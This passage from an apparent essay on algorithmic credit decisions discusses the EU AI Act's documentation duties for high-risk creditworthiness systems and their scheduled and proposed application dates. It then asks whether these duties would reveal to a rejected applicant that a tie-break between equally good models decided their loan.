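The AI Act covers training in more detail. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Their providers have to document how they developed the system, which training methods and data they used, their main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind those choices, and what the system is meant to optimise. This includes much of the information called for in the argument from hidden choices, including the objective. But the documents are for the authorities, and an applicant has no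 general right to see them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

This division largely matches de Laat's proposal to give full access only to oversight bodies. It helps applicant 3 only if the bank's documents mention the tie-break and an official notices the tie-break's effect. None of these laws expressly requires the bank to tell applicant 3 that an equally good tree would have granted the loan.
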